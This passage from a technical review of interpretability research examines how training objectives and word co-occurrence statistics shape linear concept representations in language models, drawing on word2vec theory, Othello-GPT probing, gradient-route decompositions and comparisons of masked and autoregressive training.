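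Wang illustrated the theory with a small transformer trained on next-token prediction in an artificial language of 48 tokens, where the true probabilities could be calculated exactly. Probes became more accurate as the number of labelled training examples increased from 50 to 200 to 1,000. The simulation did not include a masked model, so it provides no comparison between the two objectives.

### The middle layers

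All these theorems apply to the last activation, $f(x)$, but researchers usually probe and steer earlier layers. Nielsen and colleagues say that identifiability for intermediate layers is an open problem.

Nonlinear computation lies between a middle layer and the output, so the output distribution alone cannot guarantee linear structure in that layer. Suppose we apply an invertible nonlinear function to the layer's activations and have the next layer undo it first. The predictions stay the same, but a concept that varied along a straight line may now vary along a curve.

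Real transformers cannot undo arbitrary functions in a single layer. Each layer also adds its result to a running sum that continues to the end of the network, so a middle activation has a fairly direct path to the final dot product. Earlier layers may therefore share some of the last layer's linear structure. If so, the architecture is partly responsible for what probes find there. But Roeder and colleagues found that the earlier layers of GPT-2 matched less well across models than the last layer did, which suggests that the constraint weakens with distance from the output.

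## What the statistics of the data contribute

A rival explanation is that linear structure comes from the statistics of the text rather than the training objective. Words with related meanings appear in similar contexts, and the contexts of "king" and "queen" differ in much the same way as those of "man" and "woman". If a model's vectors reproduce these patterns, any objective that fits the same statistics should produce the same geometry, and the choice between autoregressive, masked and contrastive training would matter little.

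### Pointwise mutual information

Let $P(i,j)$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear within a few words of each other, and $P(i)$ the probability of word $i$ alone. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}.$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero when two words appear together as often as chance predicts, positive when they do so more often, and negative when they do so less often. If each of the two words makes up a thousandth of the text, chance predicts that they will make up one in a million word pairs. If they actually make up eight in a million, their PMI is $\log 8 \approx 2.1$.

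A word's PMI with every other word gives it a vector. Suppose there are only two context words, with these invented values:

| Word | "throne" | "she" |
|---|---|---|
| king | 2 | −1 |
| man | 0 | −1 |
| woman | 0 | 1 |
| queen | 2 | 1 |

Then king − man + woman = (2, −1) − (0, −1) + (0, 1) = (2, 1), the vector for "queen". This works because being royal adds 2 to the "throne" column for both men and women, and being female adds 2 to the "she" column for both royals and commoners.

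The logarithm also matters, because effects that multiply probabilities add up only after taking logarithms. For example, a third context, "princess", might have a PMI of 1 with king, −1 with man, 1 with woman and 3 with queen, since it favours words that are both royal and female. The analogy still works, because king − man + woman gives 1 − (−1) + 1 = 3. With the plain ratios $P(i,j)/P(i)P(j)$, the same calculation gives about 5, while the ratio for "queen" is about 20.

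A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of context words, which a model must compress into far fewer dimensions. Word2vec, the 2013 method behind the king and queen example, is trained to distinguish a word's real neighbours from randomly drawn words. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that this amounts to approximating the PMI matrix, shifted by a constant, with dot products between vectors. According to *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015), about 300 dimensions are enough for a close fit.

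Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, build on a more exact version of this result. It replaces PMI with a similar quantity that stays between −2 and 2:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P(i,j) - P(i)P(j)}{\tfrac12\big(P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)\big)}.$$

Word2vec approximately learns the leading eigenvectors of $M$, the patterns across the vocabulary that account for most of the variation in $M$. If $\phi_\mu$ is the eigenvector with the $\mu$-th largest eigenvalue $\lambda_\mu$, then coordinate $\mu$ of word $i$'s embedding is $\sqrt{\lambda_\mu}\,\phi_\mu(i)$. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a related account of next-token prediction, in which concepts emerge as principal components of the training statistics.

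Even in word2vec, the data do not fully determine the word vectors. The usual version gives each word one vector as a target and another as a context, so its loss determines the word vectors only up to an invertible linear map, as in the two-bit example above. To obtain definite angles, Karkada and colleagues assume that training starts with one set of vectors as a rotated copy of the other.

### Parallelograms, circles and curves

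Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, turned the king and queen example into a general model. Each word has $d$ attributes with the value +1 or −1, such as royal or not, and each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others. The PMI of two words is then a sum with one term per attribute. If $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the two words' values for attribute $k$, its term has the form

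$$\delta_k + \eta_k(a_i + a_j) + \gamma_k a_i a_j.$$

A matrix of such sums has rank at most $d+1$. Each word's vector is a constant vector with one fixed vector per attribute added or subtracted, so every attribute has a single concept direction and the analogies hold exactly.

Real attributes are not fully independent, and most combinations of them have no word. In a simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept only 15% of the words, which removed more than 97% of the co-occurrence matrix, and added noise. The word vectors still solved analogies well. On Wikipedia text, they deleted the co-occurrences between the paired words in each analogy, such as "king" and "queen", and accuracy hardly fell. Gender affects how these words co-occur with thousands of others, so a few missing entries barely change the matrix's leading eigenvectors.

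Months, years and places vary continuously and give curves instead of parallelograms. Karkada and colleagues found that how often two months co-occur depends mainly on the time between them. Each row of the months' part of $M$ is then a shifted copy of the row above, and matrices of this kind have sine and cosine waves as eigenvectors. If $x$ is the time of year as an angle, the vector for a month is proportional to

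$$(a_1\cos x,\; a_1\sin x,\; a_2\cos 2x,\; a_2\sin 2x,\; \dots).$$

The amplitudes $a_n$ shrink as the frequency rises, so the first two coordinates dominate and the months form a circle. Years do not wrap around, so they form an open curve, with ripples from the higher frequencies. In vectors trained on Wikipedia, the curve has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles cover them.

A linear probe can still read the year from such a curve, because a weighted sum of enough of the waves approximates a straight line, as in a Fourier series. In theory, the squared error of a probe that uses the first $r$ components falls roughly as $1/r$, or as $1/\sqrt r$ for positions on a map. A concept can therefore be linearly readable without varying along a line. Adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the vector for 1800 would move it off the curve rather than along it to 1900.

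The circle of months is as robust as the analogies. Karkada and colleagues replaced all co-occurrences between months with the values expected by chance, and 1,000-dimensional word vectors still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. This is possible because many other words are seasonal. "Ski", for example, appears more often near "December" than near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

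### From word vectors to language models

Word2vec gives a word the same vector in every sentence, so the theory does not directly cover language models. Karkada and colleagues looked for the predicted shapes in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, an autoregressive model, at the end of prompts such as "The month of the year is January". They found a circle for months and a rippled curve for years. For US states, the leading components varied gradually across the map, as they did in word vectors and in EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns texts into vectors.

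This match is between shapes and is judged mostly by eye. For state names in Gemma 2 2B, the first component was left out because it separated one-token names from two-token names. Years with the same final digits also had similar activations, because the model reads each digit as a separate token. In word vectors, "May" is out of place among the months because it is also a verb, but in Gemma it moves into the circle when the prompt makes the meaning clear.

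Karkada and colleagues suggest that the principles behind this geometry depend little on task or architecture. Their comparison gives only limited support for that, because EmbeddingGemma derives from the Gemma 3 language models and so isn't an independent test of another objective.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured how far co-occurrence goes inside a transformer. For the 1,000 most frequent tokens, they tried to predict the average activation at every layer without running the model on any text. They started from the model's input vectors and used its own weights, but replaced attention with a fixed table of how strongly each token attends to each other token. They then compared three versions by the average cosine similarity between predicted and true activations, after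 centring:

| What replaces attention | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own average attention | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Co-occurrence counts | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Nothing (each token on its own) | 0.80 | 0.69 |

The high co-occurrence scores are only about 0.04 above those for tokens with no context. Most of the accuracy comes from the trained input vectors and weights, which may themselves reflect co-occurrence. In a third model, Qwen-3-14B, the co-occurrence version scored only 0.26, at least partly because of a numerical instability in the first layer.

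Simple word statistics describe models much better early in training than at the end. Adler and colleagues also followed training in three Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. For frequent tokens, they replaced each attention head's output with an average that ignores word order. Up to about step 100, this did not change the loss on real text, although the models had already learned a great deal. The replacement then began to raise the loss at the same point in all three models, and the increase grew sharply around the time when models learn to continue patterns from earlier in the context. By the end of training, the larger models had lower losses, but all three had similar losses with the averages in place.

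### Hierarchies and the problem of random geometry

Many concepts form hierarchies. For example, an owl is a bird, and a bird is an animal. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) extended the theory to these hierarchies using WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree. They found that average co-occurrence between words falls roughly exponentially with their distance in the tree, and proved that, given this pattern, the leading eigenvectors separate broad branches before narrow ones.

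A four-word example shows why. Let the entries of $M$ be 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for "bird" with "fish" and for "flower" with "tree", and 0.1 for any animal with any plant. Scoring animals +1 and plants −1 gives an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. Scoring "bird" +1, "fish" −1 and both plants 0 gives another eigenvector, with eigenvalue 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The animal–plant contrast has the larger eigenvalue whenever words in the same branch co-occur more than words in different branches.

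Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on groups of 15 words from WordNet. In both word2vec and the output token vectors of Gemma 2B, the leading eigenvectors matched the theory much better than they did after shuffling the words.

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that a model represents "bird" as the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular refinement. Nava and Wyart found nearly perpendicular refinements both in Gemma and in vectors calculated from their co-occurrence formula alone, so the pattern does not require a special mechanism for hierarchies.

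Right angles between concepts may not require learning. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis of Park and colleagues with nonsense categories made of random objects, and again with random, untrained token vectors, and found the same right angles both times. "Joy" was nearly perpendicular to "sadness", though one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

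Part of the reason is whitening, a linear transformation that Park and colleagues apply to the token vectors to remove the correlations between coordinates. It pushes the vectors towards being perpendicular. The other part is simple arithmetic, as an example adapted from Golechha and colleagues shows. Take six tokens, a to f, with perpendicular vectors of length one. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a a "lant", which is a made-up kind of blegg. If the vector for a concept is the average over its tokens, then

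$$\ell_{\text{blegg}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{lant}} - \ell_{\text{blegg}}) = \tfrac13 - \tfrac13 = 0.$$

The right angle appears because the lant's token is one of the bleggs, regardless of what the words mean. A real model has more tokens than dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be perpendicular, but random vectors in $n$ dimensions are nearly so. The cosines between them have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma 2B.

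Park and colleagues also describe categories as polytopes, the many-dimensional version of polygons, with a concept such as "mammal" or "bird" at each corner. Random points also form a polytope with one point at each corner, because in so many dimensions a point almost never falls inside the shape formed by a few others.

Nava and Wyart tested the right angles with a control that gave each concept a wrong parent, and the angles moved well away from 90 degrees. This does not answer the objection, because a wrong parent does not contain the child's tokens, so the angles would also change with random vectors. Their eigenvector test is stronger evidence, since random vectors would do no better on it than the shuffled words.

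### How often a fact appears

Word statistics may also explain why a model represents some facts linearly and not others. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 24 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. For each relation, they estimated a linear map, $o \approx Ws + b$, from the activation $s$ of a subject ("France") in a middle layer to the final activation $o$ that produces the object ("Paris"). This is a weaker kind of linearity than a single concept direction, because $W$ can be any matrix. To test the map, they used it to edit the subject's activation and measured how often the model then gave a different object they had chosen, a score they call causality.

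In OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J, all autoregressive models, causality correlated more strongly with how often subjects and objects appeared together in the training data (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59). Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, relations above the threshold were nearly always linear, even at early checkpoints.

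A model can also output a fact correctly without this kind of linearity. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the causality score for this relation was only 44%. The star and constellation pairs had co-occurred about 21 times on average in the training data.

The link is strong enough that linearity scores can be used to estimate how often an object appeared in a model's training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a predictor on linearity scores from OLMo and applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true frequency in 65% of cases, compared with 42% for a predictor based on the model's accuracy and log-probabilities.

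This evidence is all correlational, though, because Merullo and colleagues did not change the frequency of any fact and retrain a model. Common relations may also be simpler, which could explain why they are represented linearly. We also can't tell from the study whether a masked model would have the same thresholds.

### Telling a data effect from an objective effect

The geometry of a network's activations can change during training even when the data and the loss stay the same. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small transformers on inputs such as "768 dark-red small-circle", each followed by one of eight labels, here "red-circle". The loss treats "red-circle" as no closer to "red-square" than to "blue-star". Theory predicts that training ends with the activations for all eight labels equally far apart, but early in training they grouped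 by shared colour and shape. The grouping weakened later, especially in larger models, as the activations moved towards the predicted arrangement.

No two inputs with different labels share a next token, so shared next tokens cannot explain the early grouping. Pairwise counts might explain it, since "dark-red" and "light-red" come before the same four labels. But those counts stay the same throughout training, so they cannot explain why the grouping fades. The grouping also depends on the loss and the length of training.

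If masked, autoregressive and contrastive models trained on the same text all arranged the months in the same circle, that would favour the data explanation. A difference would be harder to interpret, because the objectives draw different statistics from the same text. Word2vec, for example, uses neighbours on both sides of a word, while an autoregressive model uses only the preceding words. It would make sense to work out first what geometry to expect from each objective's statistics.

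The reverse experiment keeps the loss fixed and edits the training text. Experimenters could pick rare facts at random, add sentences until each fact's terms co-occur more than 1,000 times, and see whether a linear map appears. They could also remove the seasonal pattern from the whole vocabulary. If the circle of months comes from co-occurrence, it should then disappear.

Concepts that word counts miss are a better test of whether the objective matters. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a table of counts that ignores order cannot show who bit whom. Suppose models are trained on the same text with different losses, and a linear probe recovers who bit whom better from some than from others, even after allowing for its accuracy on untrained copies of each model. Symmetric word co-occurrence could not explain the difference, and the objective would be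 the likely cause.

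## Which features the prediction target makes a model learn

The objective may also determine which concepts a model learns in the first place. An autoregressive model's loss at each position depends only on the next token. Experiments with board games, brackets and children's stories suggest that this target strongly influences what models learn, but that they also learn a good deal that isn't needed to predict the next token. Working out what the target requires would therefore probably not give a complete list of a model's concepts.

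### Othello-GPT

The best-known test case is Othello-GPT, the small network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) describes the usual version of the model, an 8-layer autoregressive transformer with 25.3 million parameters, trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model receives only the list of squares played, so it has to infer which discs have flipped.

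Linear probes can read the board from the model's activations if the labels are "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that researchers also edited the activations to flip a disc, and the model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Editing along linear directions worked only with the "mine" and "yours" labels. These labels suit the prediction target because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, not on their colour.

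Much of the board can be predicted without tracking flips. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on simple facts, such as who had played on each square and how long ago, without using the model's activations. They got about 80% of squares right. The linear mine-or-yours probe on Othello-GPT scored 98.6%, which closes 92% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score. The linear black-or-white probe scored 74.5%, below the baseline, so its score gives no evidence that the model tracks flips.

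Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including T5 and BART, to predict Othello moves and found that they learned very similar board features. But a model may not need the whole board to predict legal moves. Two different boards can allow the same moves, and the model can then predict them without telling the boards apart. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, took models trained to predict Othello moves and fine-tuned them to output the board instead. When the predicted board was wrong, it often still allowed exactly the same moves as the true one.

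Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on small datasets that gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, and looked at how the models extended the labels to new games. All five architectures treated two different boards more alike when they had the same legal moves.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found that, in its models, a board probe and the next-move predictor had almost perpendicular gradients, even though both received the same activation. This suggests that the board the probe finds has little influence on the predicted move. The result may be compatible with the successful edits to Othello-GPT, because those edits changed an intermediate layer, and a model may already have turned the board into a list of moves by the time activations reach the predictor.

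### Three routes for the gradient

Why would a model learn about squares that do not affect the next move? Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, looked for the answer in the way gradients flow through a transformer during training. They call a feature useless for the next token if a model could predict that token optimally without computing it. Let $h_i$ be the activation at position $i$ in some layer. Training can shape $h_i$ by three routes:

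- Direct learning: $h_i$ helps to predict the next token, so the error in that prediction sends a gradient back through it.
- Pre-caching: later positions read $h_i$ through attention, so the errors in their predictions also send gradients back to it. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the word after "keys" does not depend on the noun being plural, but "are" does. A model can therefore learn to store the plural at "keys" for later use.
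- Circuit sharing: a transformer applies the same weights at every position. If the weights learn to compute a feature where it is useful, they will tend to compute it in other places too.

Rofin and colleagues separate the routes with a stop-gradient, an operation that leaves the value of $h_i$ unchanged but prevents gradients from flowing back through it. Let $L_j$ be the loss on the prediction made at position $j$, and $L_j^{\text{sg}}$ the same loss with a stop-gradient at $h_i$. The direct part of the gradient is what the stop-gradient removes from the loss at position $i$. The pre-caching part is what it removes from the losses at later positions, and the shared part is whatever remains with the stop-gradient in place. Together they make up the full gradient:

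$$\nabla_\theta L = \underbrace{\nabla_\theta L_i - \nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{sg}}}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j>i}\big(\nabla_\theta L_j - \nabla_\theta L_j^{\text{sg}}\big)}_{\text{pre-caching}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \nabla_\theta L_j^{\text{sg}}}_{\text{circuit sharing}}$$

To find out which route produced a given feature, they trained a model and fitted a linear probe to get the feature's direction. They then repeated the training with the same random seed and data order. At each step, they calculated how far each route's part of the update moved the activation's component along that direction towards its final value. They added these movements up over all steps to measure each route's influence on the feature.

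The decomposition also implies that a masked model has no direct route for learning features at a visible token it does not have to predict, because that token has no loss of its own. Whatever the model represents there must come from predictions at other positions or from shared weights.

### Switching the routes off

Rofin and colleagues also trained models with some routes blocked. They prevented pre-caching by stopping gradients from flowing between positions through attention. They prevented circuit sharing by using one set of weights for the early positions and another for the later ones.

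The first experiment used an artificial task called Majority. Each sequence begins with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, and the next ten tokens are drawn from whichever were most frequent in the first ten. Knowing the most frequent token so far doesn't help predict the next token during the random half, but it is essential afterwards. In the first half, probes recovered the most frequent token least reliably when both routes were blocked, and unblocking either route improved their accuracy.

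In a harder version, the second half consists of the tokens that most often followed "A" in the random first half. One solution uses two layers of attention. The first marks every token that comes right after an "A", and the second counts the marked tokens. Models with pre-caching predicted the first token of the second half with 0.99 to 1.00 accuracy, but those without it reached only 0.76. Marking a token in the first half doesn't help predict the next token, so without pre-caching there is no training signal for learning the first step.

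For Othello, Rofin and colleagues used a smaller model with 6 layers. They counted an occupied square as relevant if flipping its disc would change the set of legal moves. Probes read relevant squares better than irrelevant ones, and the gap grew in deeper layers. The 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each route were:

| Route | Relevant squares | Irrelevant squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
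| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct learning had no detectable effect on irrelevant squares. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both helped the model learn them, and circuit sharing seems to have contributed more. This makes sense because a disc that is irrelevant now may matter a few moves later, and the same weights track it throughout. These results also explain why Vafa and colleagues found models that were vague about irrelevant squares, although probes can still recover much of the board. The intervals cover only the 16 central squares in a single training run, so they do not show how much the influences would vary between runs.

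The third experiment used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Blocking pre-caching in small language models raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by about half. But probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about as well as before. Simple syntax helps predict the very next word often enough that the model can learn it from that prediction alone.

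Of the features they tested, only a token's position in the original story depended mainly on pre-caching. The models saw excerpts of 64 tokens, and in the middle layers, pre-caching influenced this feature more than direct learning did. Story position is unlikely to account for the whole increase in loss. Blocking pre-caching also prevents the model from learning multi-step mechanisms, like the one in the harder Majority task, and these probably matter more.

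Rofin and colleagues used a rougher method for Gemma 2 2B because retraining a large language model for this analysis would take too much compute. They removed SAE features one at a time and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. Features related to code and formal structure were over-represented at both extremes, among those that affected almost only the next token and those that affected mostly later tokens. But the comparison covers only the finished model, and a feature's role may have been different earlier in training.

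### Changing only the target

A more direct test is to change only the target. Yuhang Jiang (2026) did this in an appendix to *Refit the Probe*, using sequences of two kinds of bracket. Tracking such a sequence requires a stack, the list of brackets opened but not yet closed. The sequences "([" and "[(" give stacks of the same size with different contents.

Jiang trained some four-layer models to output the type of the last bracket still open, which is the top of the stack, and others to output the size of the stack. The models learned from labels giving these answers, not from predicting the next token, so the experiment is about prediction targets in general rather than language modelling.

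Linear probes then tried to read the type of the last open bracket from both groups of models. Jiang tested them only where a closing bracket had just exposed a bracket opened at least eight tokens earlier. In the test sequences, neither the bracket counts nor the last four tokens gave any clue to the answer, so guessing from them gave exactly 0.50. These are the probe accuracies in the third layer, for a transformer and for Mamba, an architecture that updates a running state instead of using attention:

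| Model learned to output | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the stack | 0.961 | 0.804 |
| Exact size | 0.543 | 0.503 |
| Size, in two classes | 0.560 | 0.548 |

The last row is a control in which the size task has as many possible answers as the contents task. All the models had the same inputs, so input statistics cannot explain the difference. The contents models had labels only at the kind of position where Jiang tested the probes, which might have helped. But the accuracies were even higher, at 1.000 and 0.855, when he trained models to output the next valid closing bracket wherever a bracket was open, which requires the same information. In this setting, the target largely determined whether a probe could read the concept.

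The effect is weaker when the target depends on part of the information. In another test with four types of bracket, Jiang grouped the types into two classes and trained models to output only the class. He predicted that probes would be unable to distinguish types within a class, and set 0.30 as the highest accuracy consistent with this, with chance at 0.25. The probes reached 0.59 in the transformer and 0.51 in Mamba. A likely reason is that a model has to remember something about each bracket to give its class later, and storing the exact type meets that need, whereas finding the size of a stack only requires adding or subtracting one for each bracket.

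The difference between contents and size also disappeared in pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters. Probe accuracy for the last open bracket was between 0.84 and 0.87 in all the models Jiang compared at similar task accuracy. It was already 0.86 in Pythia-1.4B before the model had any training on the bracket tasks. Training on a new target may therefore preserve much of what a model learned from an earlier one.

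### Deleting a direction does not delete the concept

To test whether a model uses a concept it represents but its target does not seem to require, researchers often delete the probe's direction from the activations and see whether performance falls. *Refit the Probe* shows that deleting the direction does not remove the concept. In 58 of 60 runs, a new probe trained after the deletion came within 0.02 of the original accuracy.

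Jiang gives an example. Suppose a model stores a value $y$ twice, in the activation $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second coordinate. If later layers use the first coordinate, performance collapses even though the activation still contains $y$. If they use the second, performance doesn't change even though the model depends on $y$. So we can't tell from the size of the drop whether the model needs the concept.

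The remedy is to repeatedly fit a linear probe and delete its direction until no new linear probe does better than chance. Deleting all these directions together is a much stronger test, provided that deleting the same number of random directions serves as a control. Jiang applied this test to two tasks that require a running result, including determining whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

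Deleting one direction removed at most 4.9% of the models' accuracy above chance. Repeated deletion removed 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random directions removed at most 3.9%. A researcher who deleted only one direction would have concluded that the models barely used the concept.

The stronger test has limits too. It removes only information that linear probes can decode. In wide pretrained models, it usually reached its maximum of 256 directions before probe accuracy fell to chance. In one small Mamba model, the deletion did reduce probe accuracy to chance, but the model still solved the task.

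When Tigges and colleagues removed a sentiment direction from Pythia, the model's accuracy fell. The drop shows that Pythia relied on that direction, but we can't tell from it whether other information about sentiment survived. A new probe fitted after the removal would have shown how much was left.

### A strict rule and two failed predictions

Under a strict version of the idea that models represent only what the target requires, a model encodes a feature if and only if predicting the next token requires it. A small pre-registered study tested this rule on seven kinds of data, with transformers of 0.27 to 13 million parameters. For two of the seven, the author published numerical predictions before training the models. The author predicted that a feature not required for predicting the next token would score at most 0.10 higher in a trained model than in an untrained one.

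The first prediction concerned paths through mazes. The next step depends on the current cell and the goal but not on where the path began, so under the rule, late activations should not encode the starting cell. But probes identified the starting cell with an accuracy of 0.20 in the trained model, compared with 0.05 in the untrained one. The author then weakened the rule to allow for attention copying features of earlier tokens forward, whether or not they are useful.

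The second test used logs from a web server. Under the weaker rule, the size of the first request in a session should be readable, because attention can copy it, but a running count of large responses should not, because the model would have to compute it. But both were readable, with a gap of 0.17 for the size of the first request and 0.29 for the running count (0.22 after controlling for position in the session).

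Both failures are consistent with pre-caching and circuit sharing, although the study did not measure gradients. The running count may also have helped the model predict the next token, even if it wasn't strictly required, because a session with many large responses so far may be more likely to have another. The direct route is ruled out only if a feature doesn't help with that prediction at all.

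The rule did better on music by Bach, where the position of a note within the bar should not matter for the next pitch. The trained model's advantage there was only 0.006, but the author found that result before adopting pre-registration. The probes in these comparisons had a hidden layer, so they tested whether a feature is present, not whether it is represented linearly. The author gives the copying explanation only about a 40% chance of surviving the next serious test and does not claim that any of the findings apply to large language models.

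### What the loss responds to during training

A probe can show that a concept is readable, but not whether the loss is currently sensitive to it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by tracking 12 properties of words and sentences, such as part of speech and word frequency, through the training of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B.

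They first fit a linear probe and take the $k$ directions it uses, out of the activation's $d$ dimensions, as the columns of a matrix $U$. They then compute $g$, the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the activation, at many positions. The measure compares the share of the squared gradient that lies along the probe's directions with the share expected for random ones:

$$E = \log_2 \frac{\sum \|U^\top g\|^2 \,/\, \sum \|g\|^2}{k/d}$$

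Suppose a probe uses 8 of 1,024 dimensions. Eight random directions would capture about 0.8% of the squared gradient on average. If the probe's directions capture 3.1%, four times as much, $E$ is 2. Wang and colleagues also calculate $E$ for a control probe trained on random labels, as in Hewitt and Liang's test, and subtract it from the first value to get what they call Concept Energy. When Concept Energy is positive, the loss is more sensitive to the concept's directions than to those of the control probe, which could only memorise.

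From step 64 onwards, Concept Energy was positive in 87% of measurements on Pythia-410M and 90% on Pythia-1B. Its first clear peak came before the steepest rise in probe selectivity for 11 of the 12 properties in Pythia-410M and 9 in Pythia-1B. This order is consistent with the loss first becoming sensitive to some directions and the concept then becoming easier to read along them.

But the order depends on how the timing is defined. When Wang and colleagues timed Concept Energy by the step at which it had accumulated half its total, it came first for only 4 of the 12 properties in each model, at about the same time for 5, and later for 3. There is stronger evidence that the two measures change differently during training. Probe scores usually rose and then levelled off, while Concept Energy had more than one peak in about 45% of the layer-by-layer curves.

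Probes can still read word frequency from a model's activations after the model's predictions stop following it closely. The predictions of Pythia-410M were closest to plain word frequencies at training step 256, and those of Pythia-1B at step 128. After that, the models relied more on context and their predictions moved away from the frequencies, but word frequency remained readable from the activations.

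Wang and colleagues warn that Concept Energy does not show that a model uses a concept. Concept Energy also covers only part of what training does, because each gradient in the formula connects a prediction to the activation at the same position, which Rofin and colleagues call the direct route. A concept that a model learns because it helps predict later tokens, or through weights shared with other positions, could have low Concept Energy throughout training and still become easy to read.

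## Masked and autoregressive language models compared

Researchers have trained the same architecture on the same text with both masked and autoregressive objectives, at sizes up to a billion parameters, but they mostly measured performance after fine-tuning. Most studies that fit linear probes or look for features use public models, which differ in much more than their training objective. The evidence about how the objective affects linear structure is therefore weaker than the evidence about how it affects performance.

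### The same network trained both ways

In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025), Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues trained networks with 210 million, 610 million and 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of English web text. At each size, the masked and autoregressive models differed only in their loss and attention pattern. They had the same architecture, tokeniser and training schedule, and were trained on the same texts in the same order. The team then fine-tuned every model on 12 datasets, trying six learning rates with five random seeds each.

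The masked models were better at classifying sentences and answering questions about a passage, with the largest gap in question answering. Their lead in document retrieval was smaller and shrank as the models grew. The autoregressive models matched the masked ones at labelling individual words, for example as names of people or places, and were clearly better at 610 million parameters. This advantage may partly reflect an unlucky training run for the 610-million-parameter masked model, which in some configurations scored lower on this task than the 210-million-parameter one.

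The results for sentences and questions don't show that autoregressive models lack the relevant concepts. All models used attention in both directions during fine-tuning, so an autoregressive model had at most 1,000 steps to learn to use later words as context. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also trained both kinds of 610-million-parameter model for another 22,000 steps with the masked objective. That was enough for the models that had started out autoregressive to catch up in question answering and retrieval, and to beat the models trained only with masking at classifying sentences.

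The comparison also depends on whether equal training means equal text or equal numbers of predictions. With 40% of tokens hidden, a masked model makes two predictions for every five that an autoregressive model makes on the same text. The autoregressive models were ahead for the first 10,000 of 42,000 steps in sentence classification and question answering, and for the first 20,000 in retrieval. But the masked models made only about 40 billion predictions in all of training, which the autoregressive models reached around step 17,000. Masked training therefore looks even better on these tasks when the models are compared at equal numbers of predictions than when they are compared on equal amounts of text.

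Fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, so none of these scores tells us which concepts a linear probe could have read beforehand.

### The trace of an earlier objective

In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) examined the internals of ModernBERT, a recent masked model, and its French counterpart after adapting both to biomedical text. One copy of each model continued with masked training throughout. The other switched to next-token prediction with left-to-right attention, then returned to masked training for a tenth as many tokens. Both copies had the same architecture, data and amount of compute, and both ended up as masked models, so the differences between them are lasting effects of the next-token phase.

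They compared the copies layer by layer with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. Two runs with the same objective also differ, so they trained a second masked model on the same data in the same order with another random seed. For each layer $\ell$, they then divided the difference caused by the detour by the difference between the two masked runs:

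$$r_\ell = \frac{1-\mathrm{CKA}(\text{detour}_\ell,\ \text{masked}_\ell)}{1-\mathrm{CKA}(\text{masked}'_\ell,\ \text{masked}_\ell)}$$

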